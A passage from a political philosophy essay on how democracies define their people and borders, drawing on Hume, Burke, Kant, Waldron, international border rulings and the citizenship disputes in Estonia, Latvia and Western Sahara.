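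On these assumptions, partition cut the number of permanent losers by a third. But the 430,000 northern Catholics would have belonged to the majority in a united Ireland, and the non-Catholics who remained in the south went from 26 per cent of the population to 10 per cent, with fewer votes to bargain with. The lower number of losers gives partition some support, but it doesn't show whether partition was fair to the northern Catholics.

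Changing how a majority governs can help more people than moving a border. Since 1998, Northern Ireland has had a power-sharing system in which unionists and nationalists govern together, so nationalists can hold office without becoming a majority. Political equality is therefore a reason to redraw a border only if the new border would advance it more than reforms within the old one.

### Starting with the people a state already rules

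Theuns thinks that, in practice, democrats demand a say from a government that already rules them, and that the people it rules become the demos. On this view, the boundary problem rests on the false assumption that someone first assembles a people and then gives it a democracy. The new democracy is legitimate because it is better than the regime it replaced. Theuns calls this a non-ideal account because it compares actual governments with each other rather than with a perfect one. Britain's Representation of the People Act of 1918, for example, gave the vote to men at 21 but to women only at 30. It was a great advance at the time, but it would be shockingly illegitimate if Parliament passed it now.

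Like Dahl in his later work, Theuns would give the vote to everyone who is permanently subject to the law. He also answers Schumpeter, who would let a people deny the vote to religious dissenters. Suppose 90 per cent of a country belongs to one congregation and votes to disenfranchise everyone else. If the congregation later shrinks to 40 per cent, a minority will rule the country. Because people's values may always change, Theuns argues that the vote has to cover everyone from the start.

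He concedes that his account does not settle real disputes over borders, such as those in Northern Ireland and New Caledonia. A dictatorship could be replaced by one democracy or by two, and either would be better than the dictatorship. This comparison explains why democrats may begin with the people a state already rules, but not why those people should stay together.

### Whether a people has to be a nation

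Abizadeh (2012), Rodin's opponent, argues in *On the Demos and Its Kin* that taking a people for granted leads to ethnic nationalism. In his account, democratic theorists traditionally hold that power is legitimate when it comes from the people, and they assume that this people exists before politics. No democratic procedure can then define the people, so the theorists define it as a nation with a shared culture. But culture has no clear boundaries before politics either, so nationalists end up defining the nation by descent.

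French history shows the problem with using a shared culture to justify borders. In 1863, by official figures, about a quarter of the population lived in communes where people did not speak French, and schools and military service later spread the language. Justifying France's borders by its common language would therefore mean relying on something the French state had largely created. Abizadeh concludes that democrats should stop looking for a people that exists before politics and accept that the demos is in principle unbounded.

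Christiano, Song and Theuns can accept that no people exists before politics and still keep a bounded demos, because they base it on a shared state rather than on ancestry or the shared culture that nationalists appeal to. Christiano distinguishes a common world from a common nationality, which requires people to share attitudes and to know that they share them. A Turkish-speaking nurse in Berlin and her German-speaking neighbour depend on the same courts and hospitals whether or not they feel any kinship. Song likewise does not treat nationality as the sole or primary basis of solidarity.

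The reply is weakest on solidarity. Miller reports that some theorists think any group can develop enough solidarity by cooperating politically, while others think people need a common identity first. He adds that the more people expect of democracy, the more they will look for such an identity. Song expects a lot, since she wants citizens to deliberate together and support generous redistribution. If cooperation alone cannot produce that much solidarity, she needs something like a nation, and Abizadeh's objection applies to her again.

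But if cooperation can produce it, a government may be able to justify its border by assimilating the people it has taken over. Political equality rules out the harsher methods, because suppressing a religion or banning newspapers violates freedoms that Song counts as part of democracy. That objection, though, applies most clearly while the suppression lasts. Once the grandchildren of an annexed population vote, win their share of decisions and feel at home, the border meets Miller's standard, regardless of how their grandparents came to be inside it.

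## How long possession and acquiescence are said to legitimate borders

Most people who live inside a border that an army drew long ago have never known another, and many do not want it changed. Several philosophers have thought that time helps make such a border rightful. Lawyers use the term "prescription" for gaining a right through long, open and unchallenged possession. In many legal systems, a farmer who openly uses a field for decades can become its owner if the neighbour with a better claim never objects. Whether a state can gain a territory and its people in the same way depends on what the passage of time is supposed to change.

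### Habit and the right to rule

In *Of the objects of allegiance*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked whom people should obey once governments have existed for some time. People need a government to keep order, but they disagree about which ruler would serve the public best. If each obeyed his own favourite, nobody would effectively govern, so they need a way to choose a ruler without first settling that disagreement. Hume found five such rules in use: long possession, present possession, conquest, succession and the acts of an established legislature. He put long possession first because it supports almost every established government. He wrote that nearly all of them began in usurpation or rebellion, and that "Time alone gives solidity to their right."

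Hume thought that self-interest makes people willing to obey somebody, and that habit leads them to obey the ruler they are used to. In the coordination game between East and West, habit would explain why each district expects the other to follow the old line.

Hume also explained why possession can justify a usurper's rule but not a thief's claim to a stolen coat. If possession settled who owned a coat, thieves could keep everything they stole. Taking a kingdom back usually kills many people, so Hume thought the present ruler should stay for the sake of peace, except in cases of grievous tyranny.

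His argument is about rulers, but borders also determine who is ruled together. When William of Orange replaced James II in 1689, the English got a new king but remained the same people. A nationalist in Derry may pay British taxes and obey British judges out of lifelong habit and still think she belongs in a different electorate. Habit would support the border only if people also grew used to the idea of belonging together.

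In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), Hume attacked the rival view that governments rest on the consent of the governed. Some of its defenders argued that people consent tacitly by staying in a country. Hume replied that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who does not consent to the captain's rule by staying on board, since he would drown if he left.

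Hume argued that people first obey a conqueror out of fear, then get used to him, and finally consent because they believe that long possession has given him a right. If so, their consent cannot be what gave him the right. A critic can accept this explanation of why people believe in a ruler's right and still ask whether the belief is true. Hume answered that general opinion is the only standard for settling moral questions, so long possession confers a right if nearly everyone thinks it does.

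Bernard Williams, whose work Rodin relied on, gave a reason to resist this step. He held that people's acceptance of a power does not count in its favour if the power itself produced that acceptance. A conqueror who runs the schools for sixty years can teach the grandchildren of the conquered that the land was always his. Hume's defenders may reply that people get all their political beliefs from their upbringing, including belief in democracy. That is true, but some people grow up hearing both sides. Support for a border is much better evidence of real acceptance where newspapers and opposition parties are free to attack the border than where the police arrest its critics.

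### Burke's evidence and Kant's prohibition

Edmund Burke's *Speech on the Reform of the Representation of the Commons in Parliament* concerns the electorate itself. He drafted it in 1782 to oppose an inquiry into how Parliament distributed its seats, but never delivered it. Decayed towns with few inhabitants elected two members each, while Birmingham elected none. Burke called prescription "the most solid of all titles", for governments as well as for property. He treated long survival as evidence that an arrangement works, and told those who thought the constitution bad to "look to its effects." He argued that a constitution a nation has kept for centuries is a "deliberate election of ages and of generations", and is better evidence of what suits the nation than a single vote.

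An arrangement's survival is good evidence for it only if the people who suffer under it could have changed it. Birmingham had no members to argue for its own seats, so the old distribution may have lasted because the members who benefited from it wanted to keep it. In 1832 Parliament abolished many of the decayed boroughs and gave Birmingham two seats, and the anarchy that Burke feared from reform did not follow. His appeal to effects also makes age less important. An old border has a longer record to judge than a new one, but a long record of bad effects counts against it.

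Immanuel Kant, in *The Principles of Public Right* (1797), told subjects not to look into the origin of the supreme power with a view to acting on what they found. He thought it vain to search for the historical beginning of the state, and punishable to search for it as a pretext for changing the constitution by force. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. To pass judgment on the sovereign with any authority, the people must already be united under a common will.
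2. Only the existing sovereign unites them.
3. So they cannot judge except as the existing sovereign wills.

This resembles Jennings's remark that the people cannot decide until someone decides who they are. But it gives no advantage to old borders, because Kant's rule requires no minimum time in power. He held that when a revolution succeeds, subjects must obey the new government even though it began unlawfully. If the same rule covered conquest, people would have to obey an invading army as soon as it took control.

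Kant also separated the duty to obey from the right to rule. He thought that a dethroned monarch who keeps pressing his claim retains his rights, because the rebellion against him was unjust, but that his former subjects must obey his successors. Similarly, the residents of an annexed province might have a duty to obey the annexing state's laws even though that state has no right to the province. Kant still allowed subjects to object to injustice and to emigrate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Social and Political Philosophy* adds that he wanted public criticism that could prompt reform.

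### What counts as possession in court

International courts decide the narrower question of which state a territory belongs to. They ask whether one state governed it openly, whether a rival could have known and protested, and whether the rival kept quiet. If the rival did not protest when it could have been expected to, a court may find acquiescence, which means treating that silence or inaction as acceptance of the claim.

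The best-known ruling is the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Island of Palmas Case (or Miangas)* (1928). Palmas lies between the Philippines and what was then the Dutch East Indies. Spain ceded the Philippines to the United States in 1898, within boundaries that included the island. An American general who visited Palmas in 1906 learned that the Netherlands also claimed it. The United States relied mainly on Spain's discovery of the island centuries earlier. Max Huber, the Swiss jurist who decided the case alone, held that Spain could not cede more rights than it had, and that discovery gave Spain at most an incomplete title, which it would have had to complete by governing the island.

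The Dutch had governed Palmas, though lightly. The islanders paid tribute in mats and rice, and later a tax of one florin for each man over 18, with 88 men on the list. Dutch officials or local rulers under them appointed headmen. An official who visited in 1895 thought he was the first official to set foot there, and in 1896 an official gave the island's chief a Dutch coat of arms. Huber found no record of any protest between 1666 and 1906, and he awarded the island to the Netherlands.

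Spain's silence counted against it only because the Netherlands was governing the island at the time. The Dutch government did not object either when the United States sent it a copy of the treaty that included Palmas in 1899, but Huber held that a state does not lose a place it governs by failing to answer a treaty between two other states.

In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962), by contrast, silence about a map was decisive. The temple stands on a cliff between Thailand, formerly Siam, and Cambodia, which France controlled until 1953. A treaty of 1904 set the border along the watershed, and a joint commission was to trace it. French officers then drew a map that put the temple in Cambodia. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Wellington Koo* concludes that the commission never decided on that line, but the majority thought Siam's later behaviour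 had settled the matter. Prince Damrong, the interior minister, thanked the French for the maps, and the Siamese authorities raised no objection for many years. In 1930 the prince visited the temple, where a French official received him under the French flag, and Siam did not protest then either. The court ruled for Cambodia by nine votes to three.

Singapore won a similar case over Pedra Branca, a rock in the Singapore Strait where Britain completed a lighthouse in 1851. The International Court of Justice (2008) held that the rock originally belonged to the Sultanate of Johor, now part of Malaysia, but had passed to Singapore by 1980. In 1953 an official in Singapore asked Johor about the rock's status, and Johor's acting state secretary replied that his government did not claim ownership. Afterwards Singapore investigated shipwrecks nearby and flew its ensign over the lighthouse, and some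 official Malaysian maps marked the rock as Singapore's. Malaysia had asked Singapore to take down its ensign at a lighthouse on another island, Pulau Pisang, but never made the same request about Pedra Branca.

The dissenting judges thought this evidence too weak. *Joint dissenting opinion of Judges Simma and Abraham* argues that Britain and Singapore had never shown clearly and publicly that they meant to act as sovereign, so Malaysia's silence could not count as acceptance. Running a lighthouse is ambiguous evidence of sovereignty, since Singapore also ran the one on Pulau Pisang, which belongs to Malaysia. *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard* criticizes the majority for citing acquiescence, abandonment and tacit agreement without making clear which of them had transferred title. Johor's letter makes the result easier to defend than silence alone would.

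In *Cameroon v. Nigeria* (2002), Nigeria claimed villages around Lake Chad, where its officials had run schools and clinics, and the Bakassi peninsula on the Atlantic coast. It relied partly on a theory called historical consolidation, under which a state gradually acquires title through long use that other states tolerate. The International Court of Justice called the theory highly controversial and held that it could not replace the established ways of acquiring territory. Cameroon already had title under colonial-era treaties, so Nigeria had to show that Cameroon had accepted the loss of that title, and it failed to do so. The court added that Nigeria's record around the lake covered only about twenty years, which was too short even under Nigeria's own theory, and it awarded both areas to Cameroon.

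### A rival's silence and the inhabitants' silence

All four rulings depended on whether a government had protested, not on what the inhabitants wanted. Huber required the Dutch display of authority to be peaceful only "in relation to other States". British rule in Ireland largely met that standard in the nineteenth century, when no other state claimed the island, despite Irish uprisings in 1803, 1848 and 1867.

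The rulings also contain little about how time changes a population. Hardly anyone lived at the temple, and only lighthouse staff lived on Pedra Branca. Palmas had about 750 inhabitants, according to Gaubatz's *The Island of Palmas*. Huber treated their tax payments as proof of Dutch authority and did not ask which state they preferred. Bakassi had a much larger, mostly Nigerian population, and it went to Cameroon without a plebiscite.

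The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and the United States and many other countries refused to recognise the annexation. After Soviet forces crushed the armed resistance of the 1940s and early 1950s, open opposition was rare until the late 1980s, when it became much safer. In 1991 roughly three-quarters of voters or more in each country voted for independence, which showed that the decades of quiet had not meant acceptance.

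Hume foresaw such a case when he imagined a usurper who stationed his garrisons so well that nobody murmured against him for a dozen years. When the old prince returned, the people received him with joy. Hume concluded that they had never consented to the usurper's rule, despite their silence.

A short calculation shows how fear weakens the evidence. Suppose that a share *a* of the population accepts a border and never protests, and that a share *s* of its opponents stays silent too. The chance that a silent person accepts the border is then:

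P(accepts | silent) = a / (a + (1 − a)s)

Suppose half the population accepts the border and none of them protest. If protest is safe and only one opponent in ten stays silent, there is a 91 per cent chance that a silent person accepts the border. If protest leads to prison and nine opponents in ten stay silent, the chance is 53 per cent, hardly more than the 50 per cent we assumed at the start.

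Governments may also stay silent out of fear. French gunboats had forced their way to Bangkok in 1893, and Siam gave up large territories to France over the next fourteen years. Prince Damrong's daughter, who went with him to the temple, later explained that a protest would only have given the French an excuse to take more. Her explanation is plausible for the early years but less so for 1947, when Thailand complained about its border with French Indochina before an international commission and did not mention the temple. That silence is much stronger evidence of acquiescence, because Thailand was already contesting the border.

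Staying in a country is even weaker evidence of accepting its borders than saying nothing. Kant's right to emigrate helps only people whom another country will admit. Even a person who could easily leave may stay for her job or her parents. If she left, the border she objects to would stay where it is, and the electorate would have one fewer opponent of it.

### Stable expectations without consent

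Defenders of long possession can argue that people have organised their lives around a border and expect it to stay where it is, whether or not they consented to it. This argument is strongest for people born after the border moved, who had no part in moving it. Some philosophers go further and argue that changed circumstances can supersede an old injustice.

People's expectations depend partly on the rule they think courts and governments will follow. If everyone knew that seized land had to be returned even after fifty years, fewer settlers would build on it in the hope of keeping it. We therefore cannot justify a rule that favours possessors just by pointing to expectations that the rule itself encouraged. The people who lost the land may also have expectations, such as the hope of returning to a house they still have the key to.

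Protecting people's plans also does not always require keeping the border in place. In its ruling on Bakassi, the International Court of Justice took note of Cameroon's promise to protect the Nigerians who lived there. If Cameroon keeps that promise, a Nigerian fisherman can keep his house and boat under Cameroonian rule, but he loses his place in the Nigerian electorate, which may matter more to him. Expectations are therefore a reason to keep a border mainly where people value the membership itself, or where they cannot trust the new government to respect their homes and livelihoods.

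### How long is long enough

Hume thought that a man acquires a right to a horse or a suit of clothes in a very short time, but that a century "is scarce sufficient" to establish a new government. He noted that the House of Lancaster ruled England for about sixty years while its opponents seemed to grow in number every day.

International law sets no general minimum period either. Britain and Venezuela had to write a fifty-year period into the 1897 treaty that sent their dispute over Guiana to arbitration. Huber required only that possession last long enough to give a rival a reasonable chance of discovering it. He added that the Dutch would have won even on the evidence from 1895 to 1906 alone, because the American claim was weaker still. Singapore won mainly on what happened over 27 years, from 1953 to 1980, while Nigeria lost with about twenty. Johor had disclaimed the rock in writing,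 whereas Cameroon had a treaty title and had not given it up, and this explains the different outcomes better than the seven extra years do.

Longer silence is stronger evidence of acceptance only if opponents get new chances to speak. If, as in the earlier case, nine opponents in ten stay silent in a given year, and each decides afresh every year, only 12 per cent of opponents would stay silent for all twenty years. A person who had never protested in that time would have an 89 per cent chance of accepting the border. But if the same police force silences the same nine-tenths every year, the chance is 53 per cent after twenty years, just as it was after one.

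Where people can still protest a border, time may not lead them to accept it. The Irish border is more than a century old, and many northern nationalists have kept voting for parties that oppose it. The Irish constitution of 1937 claimed the whole island until voters in the Republic voted in 1998 to give up the claim as part of the Good Friday settlement. The British and Irish governments ended their dispute by express agreement, after sixty years of waiting had not resolved it.

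Hume also noticed that people come to regard a usurper as the lawful founder of a dynasty if his descendants keep the throne. He wrote that Hugh Capet, who took the French crown in 987, was a more lawful prince than Oliver Cromwell because Capet's line still ruled France, while Cromwell's family had lost power soon after his death. This is a convincing description of how people judge, but as a principle of right it would mean that a seizure of land becomes lawful because the state that seized it held on. People living under a new border could not know whether it was lawful, and the government that had imposed it would have a strong reason to outlast their objections.

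## Which date and which list of people history supplies

Lviv belonged to Austria-Hungary in 1914, to Poland in 1930, to the Soviet Union in 1950 and to Ukraine in 1992. A democrat who wants to use history to define the city's demos therefore has to pick a year. She also needs a rule for who belongs, because the population changed too. During the Second World War the Germans murdered most of Lviv's Jews, and the Soviet government then moved most of the city's Poles to Poland.

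International law gives new states a standard date, the day of independence, and a standard way of finding their borders. It largely leaves each state to decide which people inside those borders are its citizens.

### How a province's edge becomes a border

Uti possidetis is the legal rule that new states keep the administrative borders they had at independence. The name comes from a Roman order that left whoever occupied a piece of land in possession of it while a court decided who owned it. The modern rule works as follows:

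1. A ruler divides its territory into provinces or colonies for its own administrative purposes.
2. One of these units becomes independent on a particular date.
3. The line around it on that date becomes an international border, which neither neighbour may move without the other's agreement.

The republics of Spanish America applied the rule when they broke away from Spain in the early nineteenth century. Lawyers usually date the South American boundaries to 1810 and the Central American ones to 1821. Under the rule, all the land already belonged to one republic or another, so no European power could claim any of it as ownerless.

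Finding out where the lines ran was much harder. In 1802 a Spanish royal decree transferred Maynas, a vast province in the Amazon, from the viceroyalty of New Granada to that of Peru. Peru based its claim to Maynas on this decree. Ecuador replied that the decree had transferred only the military command and the church administration, and relied instead on a 1563 decree that set up the royal court at Quito. Both governments accepted that they should keep the Spanish lines, yet they fought over the border in 1941 and again in 1995, and settled it only in 1998.

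African governments adopted a similar rule soon after independence. The Organisation of African Unity's *AHG/Res. 16(I) Border Disputes Among African States* (1964) called the borders that existed on the day of independence "a tangible reality". Member states pledged to respect those borders, except Somalia and Morocco, which claimed land from their neighbours and did not accept the pledge.

Martin Kimani, Kenya's ambassador to the United Nations, defended the choice before the Security Council in February 2022, as Russia prepared to invade Ukraine. In *Instead, we agreed that we would settle for the borders* (Kimani, 2022), he said that colonial governments had drawn Africa's borders with no regard for the nations they divided. African states kept them, he said, "not because our borders satisfied us" but because they would otherwise still be fighting each other decades later. This is the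 argument from the coordination game between East and West, applied to a case where moving the line would do great harm.

In 1986 a chamber of the International Court of Justice applied the rule to Burkina Faso and Mali, two former French colonies that had fought a short border war in December 1985. The judges wrote that uti possidetis "stops the clock, but does not put back the hands". The date of independence can therefore matter enormously. France created Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, in 1919, abolished it in 1932 by dividing it among its neighbours, and restored it in 1947. Because independence came in 1960, the rule protected Upper Volta's borders. If France had left West Africa in 1940, the rule would have put Ouagadougou, the present capital, in Côte d'Ivoire.

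### Republics, provinces and a treaty from 1900

Rulers often draw boundaries at several levels, and someone has to choose which ones to use. When Yugoslavia broke up, the European Community sought legal advice from a commission under the French judge Robert Badinter. In January 1992 the commission advised that the boundaries between Yugoslavia's republics had become international borders. Serbs made up nearly a third of Bosnia's population and about an eighth of Croatia's, and many of them wanted to stay in one state with Serbia. The commission held that they were entitled to minority rights but could not move the borders. The lawyer Peter Radan later objected that the commission had applied a rule for the end of colonial empires to the collapse of a federation.

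Yugoslavia also had two autonomous provinces inside Serbia. One of them, Kosovo, had a large Albanian majority and a clear boundary of its own. Serbia's boundary and Kosovo's were both inherited, but the European Community treated only the boundaries of republics as possible borders, which put Kosovo's Albanians in Serbia's demos. Kosovo declared independence along the provincial boundary in 2008, and Serbia still does not recognise it.

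Even where everyone agrees on the level, a court has to decide which records of the line count. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 May 2025* (2025) concerns Gabon, a former French colony, and Equatorial Guinea, a former Spanish one. The two governments asked the court only to say which legal titles bound them, not to draw their border. For the land border, the court chose the titles that France held on 17 August 1960 and Spain on 12 October 1968, the two dates of independence. Both titles rested on a treaty France and Spain signed in 1900.

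Equatorial Guinea argued that officials had changed the line since then. In 1919 two colonial governors had agreed to use the Kie River as a provisional boundary, and Spain then governed places west of the river. The court held that the governors had not followed the treaty's procedure for changing the border, and that later conduct could not make up for this. The court did rely on conduct for three uninhabited islands that no treaty covered, finding that Spain had displayed authority there continuously and without challenge.

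The court left the status of uti possidetis open. According to International Law Blog's *The Notion of Title* (2025), Gabon had argued that the principle was not a "legal title". The court did not need to decide this, because Equatorial Guinea had not relied on the principle in its final submissions. It held instead that a new state inherits whatever title its predecessor had, which in this case had much the same effect. Putting treaties ahead of conduct is a sensible rule for judges, since conduct is often ambiguous. But a family in a village that Spanish officials had governed for decades might have disagreed about which colony they lived in.

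### Whether old lines keep the peace

Kimani's argument depends on the factual claim that states fight less over inherited borders than over newly drawn ones. Carter and Goemans (2011), in *The Making of the Territorial Order*, tested this on the new international borders that secession, partition and force produced in the twentieth century. These borders followed earlier administrative lines far more than they followed ethnic divisions or easily defended terrain. Borders that followed such lines had fewer territorial disputes afterwards than those that did not, and the disputes that did arise were much less likely to lead to a military confrontation.

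Carter and Goemans think that negotiators in a hurry can agree on an old line because both sides already know where it is, and that afterwards the line gives people on either side a common expectation about where each state's authority ends.

Some of the difference may come from relations between the neighbours rather than from the border itself. Governments that part on good terms can easily accept an existing line, while a border that ignores the old lines often lies where an army stopped and leaves a resentful neighbour. Such neighbours might have quarrelled wherever the border ran. The study also concerns conflict between states, not civil wars such as Nigeria's against the secessionists of Biafra, which killed at least hundreds of thousands of people between 1967 and 1970 and kept an inherited border in place.

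Carter and Goemans therefore give a democrat a fairly good reason to prefer a known line to a new one. They help her less in choosing among known lines, since Kosovo's boundary was as much an administrative line as Croatia's. Even a peaceful border can surround many people who have no vote.

### Estonia and Latvia after 1991

When Estonia and Latvia held referendums on independence in March 1991, they let almost all permanent residents vote, including people who had moved there from other parts of the Soviet Union. After independence, both countries restored the citizenry that had existed before the Soviet annexation of 1940, including the descendants of those citizens. This excluded most of the settlers and their children, even if they had been born in Tallinn or Riga and had voted in the referendum.

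UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, estimates that 500,000 people in Estonia, nearly a third of the population, had no determined citizenship in 1992. Latvia had about 730,000 non-citizens in 1995, or 29 per cent of the population. Both groups are now much smaller. Official figures in Estonia Paradise of the North's *A look at Estonia's population* (2026) show that 4.3 per cent of Estonia's residents, about 59,000 people, had unspecified citizenship on 1 January 2026. Another 5.5 per cent were Russian citizens. Latvia has 162,682 non-citizens, about 9 per cent of the population, according to BB.LV's *In Latvia, there are over 162 thousand non-citizens* (2026).

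Only part of the decline came from people left out in the 1990s joining the demos. Latvia had naturalised 150,843 people by the end of 2025, according to the Office of Citizenship and Migration Affairs' *Statistics on naturalization*. That accounts for little more than a quarter of the fall since 1995. Deaths and emigration explain much of the rest, and some people took Russian citizenship. Few children now inherit the status. Since 2020, children of two non-citizens in Latvia have normally become citizens at birth, according to the country's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and UNHCR reports that only 44 children in Estonia had undetermined citizenship in December 2025.

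The two governments had a serious argument for choosing 1940. If the annexation was unlawful, as many other countries had always held, then the old republics had never legally ceased to exist and their citizens had remained citizens. An occupying power should not be able to change a country's electorate by moving its own people in.

But this argument shows only that the list must include the citizens of 1940 and their descendants, not that it must exclude everyone else. Lithuania, which also claimed to be the same state as before the war, offered citizenship to nearly all its permanent residents under a 1989 law.

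Population shares probably explain the difference better than legal theory does. Only about a fifth of Lithuania's residents were not ethnic Lithuanians, while the share of non-Estonians in Estonia had reached almost 40 per cent. *Report on Citizenship Law* (Järve and Poleshchuk 2019) says that Estonia's new leaders considered this a threat to the core ethnic nation. The leaders re-adopted the citizenship law of 1938 partly because of the electorate it would produce.

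Estonia took its list of citizens from before the 1940 annexation, but its working border from the end of Soviet rule. Before the war, its territory included the town of Petseri and a strip of land east of the Narva River. The Soviet government transferred both to Russia in the 1940s, and Estonia's border in practice is still the Soviet administrative line. A descendant of pre-war citizens who lives in Petseri, in Russia, can claim Estonian citizenship, while someone in Narva who has lived in Estonia since birth may not have it.

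In June 1992 Estonia's restored citizens also voted on whether people who had already applied for citizenship could take part in the first parliamentary election, and a narrow majority said no. The applicants could not vote on the question. Jennings's difficulty arose here inside a border that hardly anyone contested at the time.

### The voter list in Western Sahara

Estonia and Latvia settled their lists and held elections. In Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony that Morocco annexed in 1975, disagreement over the list prevented a vote. In 1988 Morocco and the Polisario Front, which seeks independence for the Sahrawi people, accepted a United Nations plan for a referendum on independence or integration with Morocco. Human Rights Watch's *Keeping it Secret* (1995) explains that officials were to use Spain's 1974 census to determine who could vote.

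The Polisario wanted to keep closely to Spain's colonial census, which had counted about 74,000 Sahrawis. Morocco wanted to add many people the census takers had missed. Yabiladi, a Moroccan news site, reports that a Moroccan delegation asked in 1998 for 220,000 to 240,000 voters, while the United Nations wanted no more than 100,000. Each side had a tactical interest in its own list, but a person could also have deep roots in the territory without having been there when Spain counted, because many Sahrawis were nomads and others had fled to southern Morocco after a French and Spanish offensive in 1958.

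The UN mission, MINURSO, interviewed nearly 200,000 applicants between 1994 and 1999. The figures below come from its own *History* and from the UN's *Report of the Secretary-General on the situation concerning Western Sahara* (2000). The second list covers three tribal groupings; the Polisario had disputed their right to take part.

| | Applicants interviewed | Admitted | Share admitted | Appeals |
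|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First list, July 1999** | 147,249 | 84,251 | 57% | 79,000 |
| **Second list, January 2000** | 51,220 | 2,130 | 4% | 54,889 |
| **Both lists** | 198,469 | 86,381 | 44% | 133,889 |

So there were about three appeals for every two people admitted. On the second list, 53,327 of the appeals came from people contesting their own exclusion. Three-quarters of all the appeals on that list came from Morocco, and fewer than one in a hundred came from the Polisario's refugee camps in Algeria.

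These appeals alone could have decided the referendum. If only the 86,381 voters already admitted had been eligible, and all had voted, independence would have needed just over half their votes. If all 53,327 excluded applicants had also won their appeals and voted for integration with Morocco, as the Polisario feared, independence would have needed 81 per cent of the original voters. Both governments could see this, and neither had much reason to accept a procedure that might produce the list the other wanted. In 2000 the UN envoy, James Baker, concluded that the referendum was as distant as ever, and the mission never finished the appeals.

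The mission has now ended. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft resolution supporting Moroccan sovereignty, and a Russian proposal to extend the mission for a year won only three votes. The mission's mandate expired the next day. *UN 'Stands Ready' to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts As Minurso Mission Ends* (allAfrica, 2026) quotes the UN Secretary-General's statement that the mission's departure "does not abrogate" the people's right to self-determination, but after 35 years there is still no agreement on who those people are.

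### Early dates and late dates

Defenders of inherited boundaries could try to remove the discretion by fixing a rule in advance, such as taking the highest-level administrative line on the day of independence and counting everyone who lives inside it that day. Lithuania did roughly this. A rule everyone knows beforehand would at least stop governments from searching the archives for the year that suits them.

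A late date rewards a government for moving people in, because if residence on the day of the vote is enough, an occupying state can win a referendum by building houses for settlers. An early date removes that incentive but excludes people born in the territory since then who have never lived anywhere else. The longer the gap between the two dates, the more people the choice affects.

In a country like Norway, the choice of date hardly matters. A democrat who took the border and citizenry of 1960 and updated the list by birth and naturalisation would arrive at nearly the same demos as one who started from 1990, so history seems to supply a single answer. In Estonia and Western Sahara, the plausible dates give different answers, and choosing between them requires a reason beyond the dates themselves. One democrat may favour present residents because the state's laws bind them, which is the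 all-subjected principle. Another may favour the earlier population because the later one arrived under an occupation, which requires judging how people came to be where they are.

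## Conquest and colonial rule as objections to inherited borders

In January 1961, France held a referendum on whether Algeria should decide its own future. France had begun conquering Algeria in 1830 and later turned the north into French departments, so Algerians voted in the same electorate as people in Brittany or Lyon. Most mainland voters said yes, and in July 1962 almost everyone who voted in Algeria chose independence. But the mainland had about six times as many registered voters as Algeria, so a firm no from the mainland in 1961 would have kept Algeria French by a democratic vote.

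The conquest objection to the inherited-boundaries view starts from this possibility:

1. A state conquers a people whom its own citizens outnumber, or sends enough settlers to outnumber them later.
2. The inherited-boundaries view treats everyone inside the resulting border as one demos.
3. The conquered people are then a minority in every vote, including any vote on leaving.
4. So people who benefit from the conquest can outvote the people who suffered from it, and the use of force pays off.

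The objection to borders drawn by conquest doesn't require anyone in the majority to be guilty of the conquest. A baker in Lyon in 1961 had no part in conquering Algeria, but her vote helped decide whether Algerians could leave France. Hume's defence of usurpers doesn't answer this objection because it doesn't address who outvotes whom.

The objection from conquest has weight where the conquered still exist as a distinct people and still object. A defender may reply that it would condemn nearly every border, since nearly all began in force. But force alone is not enough to make the objection succeed. Nobody in England today, for example, loses votes because his ancestors were Saxons whom the Normans conquered.

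### The line, the people inside it and the people removed

Some complaints about conquest concern where a border runs. Colonial powers and Ethiopia divided the Somalis among five territories. The five-pointed star on Somalia's flag stands for the wish to reunite them (Michalopoulos and Papaioannou 2011, *The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa*).

Many Māori object instead to how they came to be inside the border. In 1840 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, whose English text ceded sovereignty over New Zealand to the British Crown. The Māori text used a weaker word, closer to "governance", and promised the chiefs they would keep their authority. In 2014 the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears claims under the treaty, found that the northern chiefs who signed first had not agreed to give up sovereignty. Māori are now about 18 per cent of the population and live all over the country,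 so moving the border would not help them.

A state can also remove people without moving the border. Britain did this in the Chagos Islands, an Indian Ocean archipelago, when it expelled the inhabitants to make room for an American military base.

The most defensible version of the inherited-boundaries view keeps the inherited border and applies the all-subjected principle within it, giving a vote to everyone who lives under the state's laws. This helped with the American South, but it helps much less here. It does not reunite the Somalis, and it gives Māori votes, but the other 82 per cent can outvote them. People the state has expelled no longer live under its laws and so get no vote, which means a government could satisfy the principle by deporting everyone it does not want to consult.

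### Waldron's waterholes

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, a descendant of settlers in New Zealand, argues that later events can make an unjust situation just. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (2004), he imagines several groups on a plain, each with its own waterhole. Out of greed, group F forces its way into group G's waterhole and refuses to share its own, which is plainly unjust. Then a drought dries up every waterhole except group G's. Group G would then have to share its water with group F even if group F had never invaded, so justice now requires group G to accept a presence that was unjust when it began.

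Waldron calls this the supersession of an injustice. He means that the continuing wrong has ended, although group G may still deserve compensation for the original attack. He is not claiming that the invasion has become too old or too burdensome to put right.

In a harder version, group F could have walked to other waterholes if it had stayed at home, so its own aggression stranded it. Waldron thinks group G still has to share, because group F now has infants who did nothing wrong and would die on the journey.

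He sees New Zealand similarly. Its population is about twenty times what it was in 1840, many families have both Māori and European ancestors, and no other country would take in the millions who descend from settlers. He therefore rejects reversion, under which land and jurisdiction would return to the original possessors, who would then set the terms for everyone else. He accepts that apologies and at least symbolic compensation may be due.

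This differs from prescription because the passage of time alone does not supersede an injustice. A drought can supersede an injustice within a year, while other changes can make one worse. Waldron thinks Israel's settlements in the territories it occupied in 1967 are unjust, and that the conditions that helped settlers' claims in New Zealand are missing there. The Israeli settlers live within a day's walk of a state that would take them back.

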